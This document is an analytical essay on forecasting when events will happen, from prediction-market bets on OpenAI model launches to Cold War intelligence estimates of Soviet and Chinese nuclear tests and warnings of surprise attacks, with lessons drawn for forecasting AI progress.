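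US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer with using the company's confidential data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to May headlines on Fortune's *Polymarket* page. That is far more than any known profit from betting on an OpenAI launch. The charge is only an allegation, and Google's confidential data covers much more than AI launch dates, so the bets may not have been about model launches.

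Other claims rest on trading patterns. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain under a wallet address, without the owner's name. The Information found a handful of accounts that had bet, in the week before GPT-5.2 came out, that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. The owners may have worked at OpenAI, or they may have read press reports of the company's urgent push to respond to Google, which were enough to make an early launch seem likely.

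Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious bets on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on account age, trading history and stake size. The events included the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In November 2023, two days after Sam Altman was removed as OpenAI's chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made over $16,000, and the wallet was never used to bet again.

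Judging these figures requires knowing how many similar bets lost. Suppose 200 new wallets, none with inside knowledge, each bet on an outcome at a fair price of 30 cents. About 60 would win by luck, and anyone who looked only at the winners would find 60 new wallets with well-timed bets.

The strongest pattern came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history staked $309,486 on the correct outcome, an average of about $23,800 each. Thirteen strangers are unlikely to have done this by coincidence, and Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, asked whether the secret was getting out. But one person could have controlled all 13 wallets, and a confident outsider could have placed a single bet of that size.

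*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, counts losing bets as well as winning ones. It covers all 435,672 Polymarket contracts settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defines a longshot bet as at least $2,500 spent within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of these bets won, compared with 25% among political contracts and 52% among those on military matters.

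A 52% success rate can't come from fair prices, because those bets all cost 35 cents or less. But it could come from a shared mistake by the public. The Collective notes that traders underestimated Donald Trump's chances in the 2024 US election, so many longshot bets won without inside information. It considers insiders a more plausible explanation for military contracts, where a small group makes the decision and longshot bets on the winning side outnumbered those on the losing side in the last 12 hours.

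Technology contracts as a whole had a lower success rate than political ones, so they show no general sign of insider trading at the scale suspected in military markets. But the category mixes many kinds of question. The Collective rates insider risk highest for questions that an institution decides, because many people contribute to the decision or carry it out. Release dates resemble these questions, since a launch involves engineers, safety testers, marketing staff and outside partners, any of whom may learn the date.

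Contracts on exact dates also reward inside knowledge more than contracts on longer periods. In a sample of 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, those for a specific day cost an average of 10 cents and those covering more than a week cost 43 cents. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet makes a profit of $9,000 on the single-day contract and about $1,300 on the longer one. An AI developer's employee who knows the launch day therefore has the most to gain from the contracts that would give forecasters the most precise information.

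### Whether insiders make prices more useful

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended informed trading by saying that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Glosten and Milgrom's model supports part of this argument, because insiders' orders move prices towards the truth. The Collective found that some other traders use software to detect likely insiders on the public blockchain and copy their bets, which can speed up the price movement.

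Insider trading may improve a market's forecast too late to matter. Suppose a contract trades at 20 cents for 58 days, and insiders then push it to 80 cents for the last two days before a release. The Brier score falls from 0.64 to 0.04 on those two days, but the average over all 60 days falls only to 0.62. In both of the best-known OpenAI cases, the suspicious bets came similarly late, within a week of GPT-5.2 and within 40 hours of the browser launch. Someone preparing defences against a new model would usually need more warning.

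Insiders have little to add earlier, when the date is still undecided. In mid-August, for example, OpenAI had already announced its slowdown, and if it hadn't yet chosen a launch day for Astra, its staff had no date to trade on.

Trading volume also limits how informative a price can be. According to Struct, 202 traders had exchanged about $10,000 by June 2026 on whether GPT-6 would launch by 30 September, while a contract on GPT-5 launching by 10 August 2025 had attracted 1,481 traders and $3 million. The median Polymarket contract in the Collective's data drew only $5,817, so the GPT-6 contract was not unusually small. In a market that size, a small bet can move the price, whether it comes from an insider correcting an error or from someone who is mistaken or acting on a rumour. A company could even buy contracts on its own launch to make it look close.

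Employees who trade on knowledge of a launch date are also using their employer's information. Rivals can see the price and bring forward their own launches, while the ordinary traders on the other side lose money. The Information reports that more companies are making sure their insider rules for stock trading also cover prediction markets. Kalshi, a US-regulated competitor of Polymarket, banned two people accused of insider trading in early 2026. If such rules work, prices will contain less inside information, and past cases will be a poor guide to how much evidence a sudden price rise provides.

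A more serious danger is that someone who has placed a bet can change the date. On 14 August, a bet against Astra's release by 15 September cost 60 cents, so $10,000 at that price would have made a profit of $6,667 if Astra missed the deadline. A tester who had placed that bet would have a reason to report a doubtful problem late in the process, and a manager who had bet the other way would have a reason to dismiss a real one. Nobody has publicly accused OpenAI staff of either in the cases described here. The market's small size also limits the temptation, because people had traded only $13,473 on that deadline and a $10,000 order would have moved the price sharply.

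Insiders' trades can improve a forecast when they only know the outcome, but if they can also choose it, the price may be accurate because the bet helped to cause the event. A suspected example outside AI is a former US congressman who, according to a Fortune headline in June, was under federal investigation over whether he had illegally bet against his own actions on Kalshi.

### The Metaculus record on GPT-5 and GPT-6

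Metaculus members, by comparison, forecast without trading. They earn points for accuracy, so an informed member doesn't take money from the others and nobody needs to set a bid-ask spread. H559's question on GPT-5's announcement opened on 15 March 2023 and attracted about 1,200 forecasters.

| Forecast | When recorded | Median | Public release or announcement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus on GPT-5's announcement | Last before the result | 14 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 7 days late |
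| Manifold on GPT-5's release | July 2025 | About 16 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 9 days late |
| Polymarket on Astra | 14 August 2026 | About 19 September 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 15 days late |
| Metaculus on GPT-6 | November 2025 | 6 May 2027 | 4 September 2026 | 8 months late |

There is no evidence in these results that real money, or the insiders it may attract, produced more accurate dates, but the comparison isn't fair. The Metaculus crowd had 29 months to revise its GPT-5 forecast, and its last update may have come only days before the launch, while the Polymarket prices date from three weeks before. The GPT-6 forecast was made about ten months ahead by only 15 people, and its middle half, from 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028, began more than two months after the actual release. A proper comparison would need market prices and crowd forecasts for the same question on the same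 days.

An informed participant also affects the two methods' forecasts differently. On Metaculus, one employee who knew the launch date would hardly have moved the median of 1,200 forecasters. Polymarket's contract for GPT-6 by 15 September had about $1,100 in open offers, so the same employee could have moved its price a long way with a few hundred dollars.

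## Intelligence estimates of when a rival will have a weapon

Markets and forecasting crowds mostly predict the dates of AI launches that are weeks or months away. Intelligence agencies have long tried the harder task of predicting, years ahead, when a hostile government will finish a weapon it is building in secret. Governments have declassified many of these estimates, and historians know much of what the rivals were doing at the time, so they can often identify the assumption that made a forecast wrong.

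### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the predictions that the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) made in the three years before the test.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date | Earliest date late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 | 4 months |
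| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given | 4 months |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 | 16 months |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 10 months |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 10 months |

Steury writes that ORE's projections became "more precise but less accurate". The 1946 range missed the test by only four months, but the most probable date ORE had settled on by July 1948 was 46 months too late.

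ORE had very little new evidence to justify a more precise forecast. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, sent the 1948 dates to President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). He wrote that nothing learned since December required changing the earlier argument. The main news about timing was that slow progress had disturbed the Soviet leadership in the summer of 1947.

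ORE repeated both dates five days before the test. Burr (2009), who edited a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents on the test, notes that ORE gave mid-1953 again on 20 September. By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion, but ORE's analysts had little contact with the people studying it.

Hillenkoetter later told a congressional committee that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months. He could say this because ORE had published both an earliest and a most probable date, without a probability for either. The committee's chairman responded by reading out the most probable date, mid-1953. A forecast of a 5% chance of a test before 1950 would have received a Brier score of 0.90, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, leaving less to argue about.

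### The American timetable and the uranium limit

ORE's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the American bomb project. They had hoped to follow Soviet progress through scientific papers, but Soviet security soon made that impossible. Instead, they estimated what Soviet industry could support and used the American project's timetable as a guide.

The analysts based their June 1947 estimate on the American timetable. They thought the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The United States tested its first bomb 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which ORE called the "absolute lower limit" for the date of a Soviet bomb.

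The estimate depended heavily on the assumed starting point. If the analysts had placed the Soviets at the same stage in January 1947, the American timetable would have given a date of August 1949, the month of the Soviet test. They had no good way to tell which starting point was right.

The second country to build a weapon can also move faster. Steury lists several advantages that ORE's timetable left out: information the United States had published after the war, espionage, German scientists, and the certainty that a bomb could work. ORE did not believe that Soviet spies in the American project had helped the Soviet programme. Burr estimates that espionage saved a year or two. Subtracting even two years from ORE's most probable date would only have moved it to mid-1951, so ORE must have made other errors.

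The most important was about uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. The United States and Britain had also bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. ORE concluded that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviets back whatever help they had from Germans or spies.

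British intelligence forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, also based mainly on estimates of Soviet uranium supplies. Both countries' forecasts would fail if the Soviets had more uranium than Western geologists believed, so they were not independent support for a date in the 1950s. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

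Indirect evidence suggested a much larger programme. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year, so this factory was making at least 72 times as much.

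Very pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury writes that so much of it could only have had a nuclear use. In mid-1947 a source at the calcium factory supplied documents showing three railway cars of calcium bound for the plant where the German scientist Nikolaus Riehl was producing uranium for the Soviets. Wartime aerial photographs supported the factory's production figures, and CIA tests later confirmed that the calcium was suitable.

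Analysts calculated that this much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the 2,200 tons that ORE thought the Soviets had in reserve would last about three years. In June 1947, ORE reported signs of two large plutonium reactors, but said that Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project that large and that the programme was apparently going badly.

The calcium order should have made ORE doubt its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. Suppose an analyst gave a 20% chance that the Soviets had large undiscovered deposits. If they did, the chance of their ordering this much calcium was 50%. If they didn't, it was 5%, since a country short of uranium could still plan too ambitiously. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the probability of large deposits from 20% to 71%. ORE instead treated its reserve estimate as certain and used it to dismiss the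 calcium order.

The CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves in July 1948. Hillenkoetter increased the number of bombs the Soviets might have by 1955 to a maximum of 20 or 50, depending on when they built the first one, but did not change the estimated dates for the first one. This was partly reasonable, because a first bomb needs only a small part of a country's uranium. But ORE had dismissed the evidence of large reactors because it thought the reserves were small, so the higher estimate was a good reason to reconsider the dates.

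Steury offers several explanations. A CIA scientist of the time blamed hubris. The analysts were also used to hard scientific data and may have distrusted reports from secret sources, although in this case the geological data were wrong and the secret source was right. ORE also paid little attention to the bomb, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to Soviet atomic energy.

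By July 1949 American analysts had found another apparent limit in the Soviet supply of heavy water. A plutonium reactor that runs on natural uranium needs heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons. In a note on that month's estimate, the State Department reported proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. If the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, the department wrote, the stock of heavy water was "the absolutely limiting factor" and they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The department had not heard even poor-quality rumours of suitable Soviet graphite, but did not rule out a graphite reactor.

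The Soviets had in fact chosen graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the programme, told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker. In *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), the CIA worked backwards from the test and concluded that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948, about nine months before analysts wrote the July estimate.

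### China in 1964

Fifteen years later, US agencies used photographs from aircraft and satellites to estimate when China would first test a nuclear weapon. The test took place on 16 October 1964.

| Date of estimate | Earliest test | What analysts thought likely |
|---|---|---|
| April 1962 | Early 1963 | After 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 | Late 1964 or 1965, with normal difficulties |
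| 26 August 1964 | Before the end of 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | Any time | Within six to eight months |

In *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962), the agencies had no evidence that China was producing the material for a bomb. By *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), they had found what looked like a plutonium reactor at Pao-t'ou, which they thought could have started no earlier than early 1962. They allowed a year to irradiate the fuel and another nine to twelve months to extract the plutonium and build a device. On that schedule China could have a device in early 1964, or later if the reactor had started late or technical problems arose.

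New photographs in August 1964 convinced US intelligence agencies that a site at Lop Nor would be ready for a nuclear test in about two months. But other photographs suggested that the Pao-t'ou reactor had started only in late 1963 or early 1964, so its plutonium would not be ready until mid-1965 at the earliest. In *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), the agencies admitted it was odd to prepare a test site without a device nearly ready. They suggested that parts of the Chinese programme might be progressing unevenly, and judged that the test would probably come after the end of 1964.

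Chamberlain, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, withdrew that judgment on 15 October in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (1964). A second look at Pao-t'ou had shown that the reactor there had enough electrical power by March 1963 to start earlier than the agencies had assumed, and flights to Lop Nor had resumed in late September. China tested its device on 16 October.

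The device used uranium-235, the form of uranium suitable for a bomb, rather than plutonium from Pao-t'ou. The agencies reported this in *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), which has the same title as the 1963 estimate. They thought China had most likely enriched the uranium partly at a plant in Lanchou and finished by an electromagnetic process. In 1963 they had written that Lanchou could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1966 and that another process for producing it in quantity was extremely unlikely. The 1963 forecast of late 1964 or 1965 therefore included the right date only because the agencies were wrong about the material.

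The Chinese case shows how to combine several requirements:

test date = the later of (site ready, device ready)

device ready = the earliest date by which any source can supply enough material

A shortage of material from one source delays a test only if every other source is also too slow. In August the agencies considered an earlier start at Pao-t'ou, an undiscovered reactor and material from abroad, and thought each unlikely. If each had an independent 15% chance of supplying enough material by the end of 1964, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.85³ = 39%. On those numbers a test after 1964 was still more likely, so the August judgment was more reasonable than the Soviet one. The agencies had also written that a test in 1964 was possible, and they revised their judgment when the evidence changed.

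### Missiles and the five-year warning

Forecasters of missile programmes have also relied on their own country's history. In 1995, a US National Intelligence Estimate concluded that no country other than the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to threaten the contiguous United States within 15 years. It also predicted that once a country began flight tests, there would be "a minimum of five years warning before deployment", as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*.

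The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that this rule came from American and Soviet programmes, which put great weight on reliability and accuracy. It argued that Pakistan, India and Iran were developing missiles differently. A government that will accept an unreliable missile can deploy one after far fewer tests.

In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, reported that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and that the US government might not know about the decision for several of those years. On 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the launch seemed to support the commission's warning and made the 1995 estimate look complacent.

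The timing of the launch was more persuasive than it should have been. North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until July 2017, so the 15-year forecast held. The commission's forecast was hard to prove wrong, because its five-year period began with a decision that outsiders might never see. The launch was better evidence of North Korea's technical skill than of when it would have a working weapon.

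Later estimates erred in the other direction, predicting that a weapon would take longer than it did. Good Authority, a political science site, cites a New York Times report that officials told President Trump he would have at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile within six months after he took office in 2017, although a test flight doesn't prove that a warhead would survive the journey.

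American estimates of Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 were too high, which created the "missile gap" controversy. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence were more accurate about Soviet intercontinental missiles but did worse on shorter-range ones. The difference came largely from their assumptions, so more photographs or intercepted messages would not necessarily have corrected either side.

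### Iran and the date of a decision

The Rumsfeld Commission's five years illustrate a distinction that matters most for Iran:

weapon date = date of the decision + time needed after the decision

Analysts can estimate how long a rival would need to build a weapon by looking at its factories, materials and technical skill. The date its government decides to build one is a secret if it has already decided, but no one can know that date yet if it hasn't.

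In a National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, US agencies assessed Iran's intentions separately from its technical ability. They judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and said they did not know whether it currently intended to build a weapon. They also thought Iran would probably become able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015. Those dates were for when Iran could produce the uranium, not for when it would have a bomb, so the fact that it had no bomb at the end of 2015 doesn't refute the estimate.

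Iran's "breakout time" is a similar conditional forecast of how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it decided to. It excludes the time needed to make the uranium into a weapon. US officials said that the 2015 nuclear agreement lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year. News reports often shorten such statements to "a year from a bomb", which sounds like a prediction that Iran will have a bomb in a year.

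A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a country needs one year to build a weapon and has a 5% chance of deciding to do so in any year when it hasn't already. The chance that it has a weapon within five years is the chance that it decides within four:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%

The median forecast is that the country will have a weapon in 14 to 15 years. Halving the time needed to build one, to six months, raises the chance of a weapon within five years only to 21%, while doubling the yearly chance of a decision to build one raises it to 34%. An analyst who wants to improve this forecast should therefore spend more effort on the country's politics than on its factories.

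In October 1965, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee wrote that India could make a nuclear weapon within 12 to 18 months of a decision, "which as far as we know has not yet been taken". *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* quotes this report in its comparison of American, British and West German estimates. Anyone who counted from the date of the report would have expected a weapon by April 1967. India restarted formal work on nuclear devices in 1972 and tested one in May 1974, about one and a half to two and a half years later.

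According to the study, the committee overestimated India's capability in 1965. India then had several more years to improve before it restarted the work. Even so, an error of about a year in the technical estimate is small compared with the seven years between April 1967 and the test.

### How often estimates have been too early

Famous surprises are a poor guide to the overall record of intelligence estimates. A CIA essay, *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, warns that senior readers tend to judge all national estimates by the two or three that made an impression on them. It also points out that nobody can check many of the judgments, because the facts never become available.

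Political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo studied US analyses of 16 countries that analysts thought had pursued nuclear weapons. The United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran, according to Koch's *Weapons grade*. Montgomery-Amo argued that existing policy had distorted many of the analyses. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of predictions by intelligence agencies and independent experts, and found that most were also too pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons.

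Nicholas Miller's study goes further, because it counts correct forecasts as well as errors. In the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, he analyses 199 testable judgments in US estimates from 1957 to 1966 about whether countries were pursuing nuclear weapons or would do so. He excluded another 54 because words like "could" or "might" made them impossible to score. His percentages imply these counts:

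| Years of the estimates | Correct when analysts predicted proliferation | Correct when they predicted none |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 of 32 (44%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| 1960–66 | 43 of 51 (84%) | 92 of 105 (88%) |

Overall, 156 of the 199 judgments (78%) were right. There were 26 false alarms and 17 misses, but most of the false alarms came in the first two years. From 1960 onwards, there were eight false alarms and 13 misses, so assuming that intelligence agencies generally exaggerate would have been misleading in the 1960s.

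The analysts also became better calibrated. When their words implied a 75% chance, the event happened 35% of the time in 1957–58 and 76% of the time in 1960–66. Miller doubts that satellites explain the improvement, because early satellites did not focus on the allied countries, such as West Germany and Japan, where the forecasts improved. The supervising board's membership also changed little between 1958 and 1960, when accuracy rose most.

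Because the estimates normally looked ten years ahead, these scores reflect how well they predicted whether a country would pursue a weapon at all more than how well they predicted dates. After allowing for differences between countries and periods, Miller found that judgments with a narrower window were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right. The size of that difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 56 points.

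A few days after China's nuclear test, the CIA's *Prospects for a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Over the Next Decade* (1964) named India as the only new state likely to develop nuclear weapons. India tested a device within the decade, but the forecast gave only a ten-year window, so it would have been just as correct if India had tested in 1966. It also missed Israel, which is now widely thought to have built its first weapons in the late 1960s.

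Counts of overestimates can also mislead. If a country never builds a weapon, analysts can raise a false alarm about it but can't forecast its weapon too late. When most countries under study never build one, overestimates will be common even if analysts are consistently late about those that do. Many of the false alarms in Miller's data concerned countries such as Sweden, Canada and West Germany, which never built a weapon. The Soviet Union and China were both committed to building a bomb, and in each case the last full estimate before the test gave too late a date.

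*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* gives another reason not to apply the same correction to every forecast. In the Indian and Argentine cases, intelligence agencies habitually exaggerated the risk only when they expected an arms race. More information about a government's intentions did not reliably make their estimates more accurate.

### Which errors can recur with AI

Computing power is the counterpart to uranium. Suppose analysts estimate how many chips a rival has from known purchases, assuming that export controls work. The rival then releases a model that seems too capable for that many chips. The analysts could dismiss the model's results, as ORE dismissed the calcium evidence, or consider whether the rival has smuggled chips or more efficient training methods. The dispute over which chips DeepSeek used for V4 shows that such questions can stay open after a release. Evidence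 from data centres is therefore most useful when analysts revise their estimate of the rival's capacity in light of other evidence.

Forecasters can also go wrong by taking the date a rival began its own research and adding the time the leading developer needed. A follower may need less time because it can read published research, hire experienced staff and learn from the leader's public products, and it knows that the result is possible. The Soviets had similar advantages. Stealing software can help even more, because someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model without having to train it.

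A limiting input is, in one respect, a weaker guide for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. American scientists knew how much plutonium or uranium a bomb needed because they had built bombs. Nobody knows in advance how much computing power a new AI capability will need, so even a perfect count of a rival's chips would leave the capability's arrival date uncertain.

AI milestones are also harder to detect than nuclear tests. Truman could announce the Soviet test within a month because it had put radioactive debris into the air. An internal model can reach a milestone without leaving a comparable trace, so outsiders may learn of it only if the developer tells them. If a government reached the milestone in secret, an analyst might never find out whether a forecast had been right.

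Forecasters get much more practice with commercial AI developers. ORE repeated its dates for a Soviet bomb for years before a single event tested them, while OpenAI released a leading model about every 67 days between August 2025 and November 2026. Forecasters who repeatedly get those models wrong can discover a faulty assumption within months.

The nuclear record of false alarms is also not a reason to move every AI date later. Many of those alarms concerned countries that never decided to build a bomb, whereas the leading AI companies have already decided to build more capable models. For a capability milestone, these companies are closer to the Soviet Union in 1947, and the main danger is misjudging how quickly they can reach it. A release is more like the Iranian case, because a company can have a finished model for months without deciding to release it.

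## Intelligence warnings of when a decision will be carried out

When an army has massed on a border, few people doubt that it can attack. Forecasters then have to predict whether and when its leaders will give the order, which is a different problem from estimating when a rival will finish a bomb. Intelligence services call such forecasts warnings, and they have often correctly predicted an attack but got the date wrong.

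### Why the day is so hard to predict

Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, specialised in warnings of attack. She wrote *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) as a classified textbook in the early 1970s. It argues that evidence does not necessarily get better as an attack gets closer, contrary to common belief. The most visible preparations, such as moving divisions and stockpiling supplies, often begin weeks or months ahead. Once they are complete, the commander can attack more or less at will. The remaining steps, such as staff conferences, inspections and final orders, leave few traces, so there may be fewer signs just before the attack than there were earlier.

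In 1966, US agencies concluded that they probably couldn't warn of a Soviet intention to attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all, according to Grabo's article *Strategic Warning*. They took years to reverse this view. A later estimate concluded that evidence would become scarce after the main deployments and that any final warning would depend largely on chance.

Leaders also change dates after setting them. Grabo cites Barton Whaley's figures on 162 operations with a planned start date. About 51% began on schedule, 44% were late and 5% were early. Bad weather and administrative problems were the most common causes of delay. If those cases are typical, a genuine date obtained by a spy will be right only about half the time.

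Grabo therefore ranks an analyst's judgments by how far a user should trust them. Analysts have a good chance of telling whether an adversary is preparing to attack. They are less reliable on whether the preparations are complete, less reliable still on when they will be complete, and least reliable on which day the attack will come.

In 1968 US analysts gave too much weight to when the Soviet Union might invade Czechoslovakia. By 1 August, Soviet and allied forces had largely finished deploying for an invasion, and US intelligence judged them ready. When Soviet leaders reached a political agreement with the Czechoslovaks instead, the analysts began to stress the danger less, although more Soviet units were still moving into Poland. The invasion began on the night of 20 August.

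Those quiet weeks were weak evidence against an invasion. Suppose an analyst on 1 August gave a 60% chance of invasion, spread evenly over the next 60 days. After 20 days without one, the chance of an invasion in the remaining 40 days would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 50%, but the chance of one on the next day would have risen from 1% to 1.25%.

### Germany's postponed attack, 1939–40

Hitler planned to attack in the west on 12 November 1939. Hans Oster, a colonel in German military intelligence who wanted to bring down the Nazis, gave the date to Gijsbertus Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. But on 7 November Hitler postponed the attack.

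Keitel (1939), the head of the German high command, and his operations chief, Alfred Jodl, issued orders that postponed Germany's attack in the west at least eleven times between 7 November 1939 and 13 January 1940, usually because of the weather. Each new date was 7 to 20 days away, and Hitler could still call off the attack as late as 11 p.m. the night before. Most of the orders gave only the earliest possible date and the time of the next decision, so no spy could have reported anything more definite.

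Stoddard recounts that Sas reported the dates and the postponements, and that his government believed him less each time. In early April 1940 Oster warned him that Germany would invade Denmark and Norway on 8, 9 or 10 April. Germany invaded on the 9th, which restored some of Sas's credibility. On 3 May Oster told him that the western attack was set for early May.

Oster can't have given a week's warning of the final date, 10 May, as Grabo says he did. On 7 May Jodl cancelled the existing orders and announced that Hitler would choose the new day only at noon the day before. The German journal APuZ (1955) also points out that Oster couldn't have revealed 10 May before 7 May, because nobody had yet chosen it. On the evening of 9 May, hours before the attack, Oster checked that Hitler had not cancelled again and told Sas.

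Grabo writes that the Dutch ignored the warnings and didn't alert their forces, while Stoddard says they did what they could at that late hour. Grabo also reports that Belgium put its forces on general alert, but that the French seem to have ignored a firm warning from their own intelligence service on 9 May.

The Dutch had treated missed dates as evidence against the source. Whaley found that the more false alerts came before an attack, the more likely it was to achieve surprise, and that Oster and other excellent sources lost credibility because an enemy had merely postponed. How much credibility a source should lose depends on how often genuine plans change. Suppose a government starts out 70% sure that a source has real access, and an impostor's dates come true 2% of the time:

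| Missed dates in a row | Belief in the source if half of genuine dates hold | Belief if one genuine date in 30 holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 54% | 70% |
| 3 | 23% | 69% |
| 5 | 7% | 69% |

The middle column uses Whaley's 51%. The last column fits Hitler better, because Grabo reports that he supposedly postponed the attack 29 times. A government that understood how often he changed his mind should have kept trusting Oster but given each new date only about a 3% chance.

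### Israel's theory of when Egypt would fight

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur. Israeli intelligence had seen their armies mass on both fronts and had copies of Egypt's war plans. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official Israeli inquiry, blamed the intelligence failure partly on a fixed theory known as "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and Syria would not launch a full-scale attack without Egypt.

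The theory led intelligence officers to explain every warning as harmless. They took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise and the Syrian one for a defensive move, although both deployments were larger than any before. On 5 October they still rated war as "low probability". The theory may also have been about the wrong kind of war. Egypt's immediate aim was to take a strip about 10 kilometres wide along the Suez Canal, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. Such a limited attack needs less air power than one deep into Israel.

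Earlier false alarms had made the theory more convincing. Ashraf Marwan, an aide to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, secretly worked for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Revealing the source*, he had reported a coming war in December 1972 and again in spring 1973, but no war came either time. Preparing for a possible war that summer had also cost 60 million shekels above the existing budget, according to committee testimony quoted by Ynetnews.

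Late on 5 October, Marwan told Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, that Sadat intended to attack the next day. Marwan wasn't certain, because he had seen Sadat change his mind about the date many times. Sadat had decided on war by 25 September but had told no one the date, according to Ynetnews' account of Zamir's telegram. So for most of that time only Sadat could have confirmed the date, and he might still have changed it.

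Marwan had the right day for the attack but the wrong hour. Every Egyptian plan that Israel had seen had the attack starting at sunset, which was 5:20 p.m. on 6 October. He didn't know that two days earlier Egypt's war minister and Syria's president had compromised on 2 p.m., as Uri Bar-Joseph explains in *The Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel in the Yom Kippur War*, a book extract in The Daily Beast.

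Zamir's telegram gave the time only as "in the early evening", according to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* (2023). At about 4:30 a.m. the director of military intelligence told the army to expect war at 6 p.m. The attack came at 2 p.m., so the army had nine and a half hours instead of 13 and a half, about 30% less time than it expected. The Agranat Commission found that this disrupted the deployment of regular forces, especially along the canal. When the sirens sounded, Prime Minister Golda Meir was telling her cabinet that the attack might come at 4 p.m.

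The worst error was to count on a timely final warning. The director had promised the army enough notice for an orderly call-up of its reserves, which made up 80% of its ground forces. The Commission found no basis for this promise, but the army relied on it and so had no detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts with regular troops alone.

### India's declared intention

During the Indian election campaign of early 1998, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) said it would "go nuclear" if elected. It took office leading a coalition, and India began a series of nuclear tests on 11 May. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* states that US agencies had no advance knowledge of the tests. The CIA's director said, "We did not get it right," in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (Tenet, 1998).

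David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who led a review of the failure, said at a press conference transcribed by the Federation of American Scientists that US officials had assumed everyone else would "work like we work". They couldn't see why India would give up economic benefits by testing. *Intelligence Notes*, from AFIO, an association of former US intelligence officers, adds that analysts had reportedly also discounted the BJP's pledge because they thought politicians often break campaign promises.

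The BJP also had a reason to test quickly. Its previous government had lasted only 13 days and its new one depended on a coalition of 14 parties, which Jeremiah thought made it determined to move fast. Leaders who may soon lose power have less reason to wait, so a forecaster who took the pledge seriously should have put a large share of the probability on a test in the government's first months.

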